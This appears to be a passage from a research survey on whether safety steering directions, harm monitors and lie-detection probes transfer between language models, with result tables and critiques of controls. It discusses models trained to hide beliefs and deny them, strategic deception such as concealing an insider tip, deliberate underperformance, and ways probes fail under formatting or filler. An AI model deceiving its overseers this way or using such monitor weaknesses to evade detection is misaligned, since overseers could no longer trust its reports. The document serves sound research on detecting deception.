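Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, carried a direction from chat models to image generators. They computed it from 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe the same scene except for one detail, such as a bloodied corpse in place of a man lying still. Their anchor inputs were photo captions and encyclopedia text. They added the mapped direction to the activations of the generator's text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into vectors.

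Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied chat models that can call software tools, for example to filter job applicants. Their direction tracks how often a model proposes a tool call that advances a harmful request. They carried it from three models to larger models in the same families, including from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, with a linear map they fitted to 1,024 harmless tool-use requests.

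The table compares these designs with that of *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, in which Lee and Kondor moved safety monitors between models.

| Study | What it carried | Class of map | Texts for the fit | Main comparisons | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Vectors for 11 concepts | Linear | The concept's own texts, or another concept's | Own vector, random matrix | Steering |
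| Poppi and colleagues | Direction from unsafe to safe image prompts | Rotation, linear, nonlinear | Harmless captions and encyclopedia text | Own direction, random direction | Steering |
| Bonás and colleagues | Direction for harmful tool calls | Linear | Harmless tool-use requests | Own direction, random directions, shuffled labels | Steering |
| Lee and Kondor | Five monitors | Linear, between probe-visible quotients | Unlabelled texts | Monitor in its original model, untrained network | Reading |

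Unlabelled texts may include harmful ones. The argument about means does not depend on labels, so a map can fit the harmful mean even if no one has labelled the harmful texts.

Harmless anchors determine the map only along directions in which harmless texts vary. Suppose the harm direction in the first model is v = (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate varies in harmless text, perhaps because it tracks how blunt the wording is, and the second varies only in harmful text. A linear map fitted with a penalty on large weights sends the second coordinate to zero, because the anchors don't vary along it. The map preserves only (0.6, 0), which has 36% of the squared length. If the researcher then rescales the mapped vector, its length no longer reveals the loss. The vector might still make the second model refuse, even though it would represent only bluntness.

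Real maps lose parts of this size. Bonás and colleagues' map uses only the 256 directions along which the smaller model's activations on harmless requests varied most. These contained 24% of the squared length of the Qwen direction, 42% of the Llama direction and 59% of the Ministral direction. The Qwen pair still had by far the largest effect, so the 24% that the map kept was enough to change behaviour. Harmless anchors therefore make a successful transfer stronger evidence of correspondence, but they also favour the parts of a direction that harmful and harmless texts share.

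### Random, native and shuffled directions

Poppi and colleagues tested their vectors on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. The table shows results for two generators, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source. "Native" means the direction computed in the generator's own text encoder. FID measures how far images for harmless captions differ from a reference set, so a higher value means worse images.

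| Vector added | Flux1-Schnell, unsafe rate | Flux1-Schnell, FID | Z-Image-Turbo, unsafe rate | Z-Image-Turbo, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 29.2 | 0.304 | 31.7 |
| Random | 0.281 | 31.8 | 0.171 | 45.8 |
| Native | 0.085 | 35.3 | 0.091 | 42.1 |
| Mapped by rotation | 0.038 | 34.4 | 0.002 | 73.5 |
| Mapped linearly | 0.110 | 35.5 | 0.105 | 42.2 |
| Mapped nonlinearly | 0.114 | 34.4 | 0.121 | 42.7 |

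The result is strong for Flux1-Schnell, where the rotated vector cut the unsafe rate from 0.307 to 0.038 and harmed the images no more than the native vector did, while the random vector did almost nothing. The Z-Image-Turbo results show that the unsafe rate can be misleading on its own. A random vector removed nearly half of that model's unsafe images, apparently by degrading images in general, and the rotated vector's near-perfect score came with by far the worst image quality.

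One possible reason the rotated vector beats the native one is that a rotation cannot shrink any part of the direction. It gives full weight to parts that the anchors barely determine, and these may disturb the generator more. The linear map's results look less impressive but are better evidence of correspondence. They are close to the native direction's in both safety and image quality, in this generator and the two others in the study, as one would expect if the map had roughly found the native direction.

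The nonlinear map had no clear advantage, and Poppi and colleagues infer that the transferable structure is largely linear. But the comparison is not quite even, because a nonlinear map F sends a direction v to F(h + v) − F(h), which depends on the starting point h. Poppi and colleagues fed the direction itself into the network, which amounts to starting from the average anchor, and applied that one result to every prompt.

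Bonás and colleagues tested adding and subtracting their direction, with 800 responses per condition. Adding it raised the share of responses with harmful tool calls by 76 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B, by 4 in Ministral-3-14B and by 28 in Llama 3.1 70B. Subtracting it lowered the share by 8 points in Ministral and by 35 in Llama, where the rate fell from 48% to 13%. Qwen made too few harmful calls for a test of subtraction. When three different AI judges labeled the calls, the reduction in Llama ranged from 12 to 39 points.

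No random direction of the same length changed the rate of harmful calls by more than 1.63 points. Bonás and colleagues also ran a harder control, computing a direction after shuffling the labels marking which requests led to harmful calls. Adding this shuffled-label direction in Llama 70B raised the rate by 46.5 points, more than the transferred direction did. In Qwen it had no effect, and subtracting it in Llama achieved half the reduction of the transferred direction. A shuffled-label direction is still a weighted sum of real activations, so it lies along dimensions in which activations differ between prompts, whereas a random direction mostly doesn't. Beating random directions is therefore too easy a test, and one shuffled direction per model is too few to show how often a meaningless direction works.

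At equal length, the native direction reduced harmful calls by 11 points in Ministral and the transferred direction by 8. In Llama, the reductions were 30 and 35 points. These similar effects are encouraging, but the two directions may still differ, since several directions can have similar effects, as with refusal in Gemma. Showing that they match also requires measuring how close the transferred direction is to the native one, using a stated inner product.

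### Monitors instead of steering vectors

Lee and Kondor tested whether probes trained on one model can read concepts in others. They trained 11 linear probes on Qwen2.5 7B, for toxicity, jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), harmful content, sentiment, moderation and six narrower categories of harm. They aligned only the directions that these probes measure with those of other models, using no labels from the receiving models. The table gives the AUROC.

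| Monitor | Qwen 7B (source) | Qwen 14B | Mistral 7B | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The toxicity monitor transferred well even to Mistral, a model from another company, and comparison with the untrained network shows that this required training. The harmful-content monitor lost almost no accuracy when transferred to Mistral, but it wasn't very accurate to begin with, and the untrained network achieved almost half of its advantage over guessing. Even an untrained network distinguishes words, so much of this monitor's success could come from vocabulary. The jailbreaking monitor worked well within the Qwen family but poorly outside it, so a developer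 who tested it only on Qwen models would have been far too confident that it transfers.

Lee and Kondor also used the transferred probes to choose between answers. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt, and one was selected by the probes' scores. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 40% to 20% in Qwen 3B and from 74% to 58% in Mistral. The selected answers refused 5% to 6% of harmless prompts. This result has practical value, but it only tests reading, since the method doesn't change the model's activations.

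Lee and Kondor also repeated their synthetic test of coverage on real safety data. They trained eight probes and held out three concepts, including privacy violations. Only 1.4% of the probe direction for privacy lay within the space that the eight probes span. The privacy probe had an AUROC of 0.68 when they moved it to Mistral through that space, and 0.93 when they used a map between the full activation spaces. In a larger test, they classed five of 21 concepts (24%) as "silent failures", meaning that the full map transferred them well although the probes did not cover them.

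The name is confusing because those monitors worked, but without labels from the new model, there was no sign that they would. The 0.93 is more relevant to the question of shared concepts because it shows that a linear map fitted without privacy labels can carry a privacy probe from Qwen to Mistral. At 0.68, a probe that has lost nearly all of its own direction still beats guessing, probably because privacy violations tend to occur together with other kinds of harm that the eight probes do detect.

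### Harm, topic and tone

The direction that Poppi and colleagues transferred between models most likely represents content such as blood or nudity, rather than harm itself. It is unlikely to represent refusal, because the text encoder they steered in the Flux image generators is not a chat model and never refuses anything. It is also unlikely to represent a general difference in scene, because their prompts were matched. They used the same method to remove Taylor Swift and Adidas shoes from images, with convincing examples, so the method seems to transfer many kinds of descriptions. This is good evidence that language models and image generators represent gore in linearly related ways, which may be enough for an image filter. It is little evidence about whether two chatbots share a judgement that a request is wrong.

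The obvious correlate of harmful tool calls is a readiness to call tools at all. Bonás and colleagues computed a direction for calling any tool. At equal length, subtracting this tool-calling direction reduced harmful calls by 28 points in Llama 70B, compared with 35 for the transferred direction, and in Ministral it reduced them more than the transferred direction did. In Qwen, however, adding the tool-calling direction raised harmful calls by only 19 points, compared with 76 for the transferred direction.

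That overlap makes readiness to use tools a serious rival explanation, but it can't fully explain the result. Subtracting the transferred direction in Llama 70B did not lower the model's accuracy on legitimate tasks that require a tool, as it should have if the model had only become reluctant to call tools. The direction for calling any tool was also derived from harmful requests, so it may partly represent willingness to comply with them.

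The experiments with Qwen and Mistral don't show whether the monitors detect harm, hostile wording or a set of topics. Testing the monitors on requests that separate these, such as the earlier ones about old ammunition and the grandmother's house, would help researchers tell which. They could keep such requests out of both the probe's training data and the anchor inputs.

Researchers could also carry two directions through the same map. One would separate harmful from harmless requests among those the model refused, since chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests. The other would separate refused from answered requests among harmful ones, which is the contrast used in *ALTSTEER*. If a map fitted on harmless texts sent each direction close to its own counterpart in the second model and not to the other direction's counterpart, a single shared correlate such as a violent topic could no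 longer explain both results.

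## Deception and honesty features across models

Refusals are easier to identify than lies, because a chatbot that gives a false answer may have been mistaken or playing a role the user assigned. Studies of deception and honesty features mix several such cases, so two models can share a feature under one definition but not another.

### What the studies call deception

A chatbot that says the Sun travels around the Earth is wrong, but it is lying only if it believes otherwise. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) relies on the model's *default belief*, the answer it gives consistently over five samples as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie.

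| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe otherwise? | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | No | The model lacks the knowledge and fills the gap |
| Instructed lie | Yes | Yes | A prompt tells the model to lie or to play a liar |
| Strategic deception | Not always | Yes | Misleading someone serves a goal |
| Trained reflex | Yes | Not when it answers | Fine-tuning has tied the answer to the question |

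Strategic deception can consist entirely of true statements, as when a trading assistant acts on an insider's tip and then lists only the public reasons for the trade. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) raises the concern that some false statements are only trained reflexes. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green, for example, may have learned only to produce those words. The paper surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A probe may therefore fail to detect lies in such models because the models are not lying.

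The definitions of lying also conflict. If a prompt makes a model play a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its denial that the Earth is round as a lie, because the ordinary assistant disagrees. Cooney and colleagues point out that the model might sincerely adopt the character's belief, in which case the reply isn't a lie under their definition.

Two models can match on truth and differ on lying. Suppose model A's activations are (t, b), where t records whether a statement is true and b records whether the model is contradicting its own belief, while model B's activations contain only t. On texts that the models only read, b is always 0, so a map fitted to those texts transfers A's truth probe to B perfectly, even though B has no counterpart to A's lie probe.

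Trained models can differ in a similar way. Cooney and colleagues' probe reads a model's activation as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". Von Klinski and colleagues trained this probe separately on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. Both versions ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly, even when the context made the false answer more likely. Von Klinski and colleagues then made the false answer obey a formatting instruction that the true answer broke. Gemma's probe still had an AUROC near 1, but Llama's fell to 0.141, so it usually ranked the false answer as more honest.

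### Truth directions in one model after another

Evidence that truth directions recur is older and stronger than the evidence for lying. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that Llama models separate true from false statements along a linear direction, and that a probe trained on one topic often works on another. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found a similar structure separately in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. They needed two directions, because probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. In simplified form, their model of an activation is

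h ≈ m + τt_G + τp t_P,

where m is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction is t_G, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips under negation.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P. If the two directions are orthogonal, its score for a negated statement is, apart from a constant,

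τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if the two lengths are equal, and reverses the true and false labels if t_P is longer.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how the balance between the polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, and the general truth direction, t_G, changes across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 labelled almost all negated statements incorrectly. The two shares were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. In later layers, t_G dominated and the probes handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the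 model's processing. Comparing an early layer of one model with a middle layer of another could therefore suggest that the models represent truth differently, even if their representations would match a few layers later.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way that separately trained models could each develop a truth direction, and reproduce it in a one-layer transformer. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training data, and false ones near false ones, then telling true from false helps a model predict the text. This would explain why truth directions recur across models without requiring any of their coordinates to match. However, according to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and whether one does is closely related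 to its capability.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether the probes only pick up wording by training classifiers on the text alone, using short runs of letters and words. On Marks and Tegmark's statements about which of two numbers is larger, such a classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's success there is little evidence that it detects more than wording. Transfer between topics is stronger evidence, because a text classifier trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations was at chance (49%), while the published probes reached 97%.

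### Lies that the probes miss

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe also worked on the other four kinds, but the probes mostly failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonesty, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

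A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, and Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists alongside specialized ones. However, a probe could pass the same test without a general truth direction, because one weight vector in a space of 8,192 dimensions can add up several unrelated detectors.

They also found that a modified cosine between two probes predicts almost perfectly how well one works on the other's data (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine):

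w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. One of the probes learned from those very texts and classifies them almost perfectly, so the close prediction is less surprising than it looks. For comparing models, though, the measure has a real advantage. Under an invertible affine map, the weights change by the inverse transpose of A and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so A cancels. One can therefore ask whether truth and flattery are equally related in two models without fitting a map between them.

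In Llama models, the relation between truth and flattering lies differs before and after chat training. Truth probes detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. If chat training can change a single model this much, a truth probe that transfers between two companies' chatbots is weak evidence about flattering lies.

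Probes trained on prompted lies also depend on the prompts used. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to tell honest from dishonest system prompts. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance in Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B, far more than the layer or the facts used, so this sensitivity to prompts recurs across model families. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests of concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained with labels from those tests reached at least 0.869 using only 100 directions taken from the role-play data. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to detect the other kinds of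 deception, but the role-play probe relied on something else.

Von Klinski and colleagues identify some of what such probes rely on. They prompted models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. They first compared each character's false answers with the ordinary assistant's true ones, so a probe could separate the two using the system prompt alone. In a second test, they placed both answers after the character's prompt. A third test used the formatting trick, in which the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and gives either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

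| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The "did you lie?" question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

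The last row shows their own probe. Its perfect score on formatting was expected because its training data put truth in conflict with obedience, but that data did not include the characters. On the characters, the probe scored at least 0.900 across Llama and two Gemma models. This is good evidence that a signal for default belief recurs in both families, at least when a prompt causes the deception.

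Lies that a model has been trained to tell are harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained detectors separately for 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and on prompted lies the detectors worked better in more capable models. They then fine-tuned Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. The model revealed this belief by using feminine endings when it translated the user's words into French, but denied it when asked. On these fine-tuned models, the median balanced accuracy of a probe for dishonest instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and that of a "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated the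 two well.

### Rift: one probe in three model families

All of these probes were trained and tested on the same model, so they provide evidence about recurrence. Testing correspondence requires applying a probe trained on one model to another. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once plainly and once in a role-play that called for a false answer. Nyoma turned every activation into a relative representation, here a list of its cosine similarities with 48 neutral anchor prompts, and trained a probe on one model's lists. In the other two families, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. The method doesn't fit a map to the deceptive prompts, so the difference-in-means argument that undermined some refusal transfers doesn't apply.

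Nyoma also varied how the lies were produced. The mean was 0.821 when a probe trained on role-play lies in one model family was tested on lies from a bluffing game in another, or the reverse. The paper reports in one place that 16 of the 18 transfers across formats were statistically significant, but implies 17 in another.

The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length and tested transfer again. Between Qwen and SmolLM2, the AUROC was still 0.87 to 0.90, but from Qwen to Phi-3 it dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe still separated the two classes but ranked padded honest answers as more deceptive than almost every lie. Nyoma suspects that the filler disturbs Phi-3 in particular, and it did move that model's activations unusually far. Even so, a deception detector shouldn't reverse its ranking when filler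 is added before an honest question.

A probe trained on English lies also detected lies perfectly in four other languages when length was matched. But that experiment used only Qwen and facts about capital cities, so it is evidence of transfer across languages within one model, not across models. The study also has only one author, its cross-family tests used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and 24 facts is a small sample.

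### Hallucination probes on another model's activations

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hallucination probe built for one model works on activations mapped from another. They trained a nonlinear map on about a thousand ordinary instruction-following conversations to predict the activations at each layer of the probe's model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers. They then applied the probe to mapped activations from trivia questions. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, the results were modest but better than those of simpler maps.

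| Map | Models of similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| One layer at the same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |

The figures are AUROCs. The maps were not fitted to hallucinations, so the transfer is evidence of some correspondence between the models, but perhaps only in which questions they find difficult. The maps use the activation at the last token of the prompt, so the probe is probably applied before the model answers. Most models fail on obscure questions, so a probe that detected only obscurity would also transfer. Testing only on questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't would rule out that explanation. A model that hallucinates doesn't know the answer, whereas a model that lies does, so a shared hallucination feature is little evidence about lying.

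### Reading a feature without being able to steer with it

Nyoma also tried to control lying with a steering vector, the average difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations when it lied and when it answered honestly. Adding the vector to honest runs produced no plausible lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lying runs restored no true answers in eight. A looser criterion had counted all eight additions as successes because the correct word no longer appeared, but the model was writing nonsense, such as "Harmony" instead of "Mercury".

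Nyoma concludes that the direction that detects lies across model families can't produce them. The experiments don't quite show this, because the probe that worked across families scores a list of 48 cosines, while the steering vector lies in Qwen's own activation space. Eight attempts is also a small sample, since a method that works 30% of the time would fail on all eight about 6% of the time.

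A larger study supports the same conclusion, though its effects are small. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with directions that were each specific to one kind of truth, and with a general direction. They measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones on factual questions. The specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The researchers suggest that general directions may be better suited to monitoring than to control.

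If a feature can be used to detect lying in two models but not to steer them, it supports a claim about shared detection. A probe needs only a score that tends to be higher when the model lies, and that score may reflect a cause of the lie, a consequence, or something that accompanies it. Suppose two models each choose a false answer, and a later layer in each then registers that the answer conflicts with the model's stored information. A probe for this conflict could work in both models, and the correspondence would be real. Yet one model might have chosen the false answer to protect a goal and the other to obey an instruction. Adding the conflict signal to an honest run would not make either model lie, because the signal arises after the choice.

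Failed steering doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. The researcher may have picked the wrong layer or strength, or the vector may signal "lie" without specifying which falsehood to tell. Successful steering would be better evidence, but parasite features show that a map can pair a direction that only detects deception with one that only steers.

Detection is enough for a monitor as long as the new model's lies produce the same signal. Without evidence about the mechanism, a developer has little reason to expect that signal from a kind of lie the probe was neither trained nor tested on.

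### How a probe for role-play wording would pass

Suppose two models represent whether a prompt proposes a game but represent nothing about lying. Suppose also that there are two anchor prompts, the opening of a story and a factual question, and that the cosines with them are as follows.

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt, false answer | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Plain question, true answer | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) |

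A probe trained on model A could subtract the second cosine from the first. It would score every lie 0.4 and every honest answer −0.4 in both models, so the cross-model AUROC would be 1. Testing on new facts or topics won't expose the error, because the template stays the same. Shuffling the labels won't either, because the wording does predict the original labels. A bluffing game may not help much, because it is also a game. If its prompts have cosines of (0.5, 0.3) in model B, they score 0.2, well above the plain questions.

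Garg found something similar when re-examining probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations. The conversations were role-played, and a classifier given only the text was 92% to 98% accurate, about the same as the probes.

To expose a wording probe, an experimenter has to vary the wording and the honesty separately, in formats that the probe has not seen:

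| New test text | Probe for role-play wording | Probe for lying |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story lies to win | High | High |
| A character in a story tells the truth to win | High | Low |
| Plain question, model lies without being told to | Low | High |
| Plain question, honest answer | Low | Low |

The second and third rows matter most. All the prompts should have the same length, preferably by being written that way rather than padded, since filler can have its own effect, as it may have in Phi-3. A text-only classifier trained on the original lies should perform at chance on the new set. For the third row, Cooney and colleagues' models are a start, because they lie without being instructed to in the prompt and there is separate evidence of what they believe. But they all derive from two closely related Qwen models, so a cross-family test would need similar models built on, say,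 Llama and Gemma.

The last step is a causal test in each model. The experimenter would derive a lying direction in the first model, transfer it to the second with a map fitted to other texts, and add and subtract it while the model answers plain questions. The test should count as a success if the model gives a coherent false answer to a question it can answer, or a true answer where it would otherwise have lied. The experimenter would compare the transferred direction's effect with that of the second model's own lying direction, and with that of a direction computed from shuffled labels, which shows how much any change of that size would do. If the transferred direction fails while the second model's own direction works, the models may still share a feature that detects lying, but the experiment has not shown that they share one that controls it.
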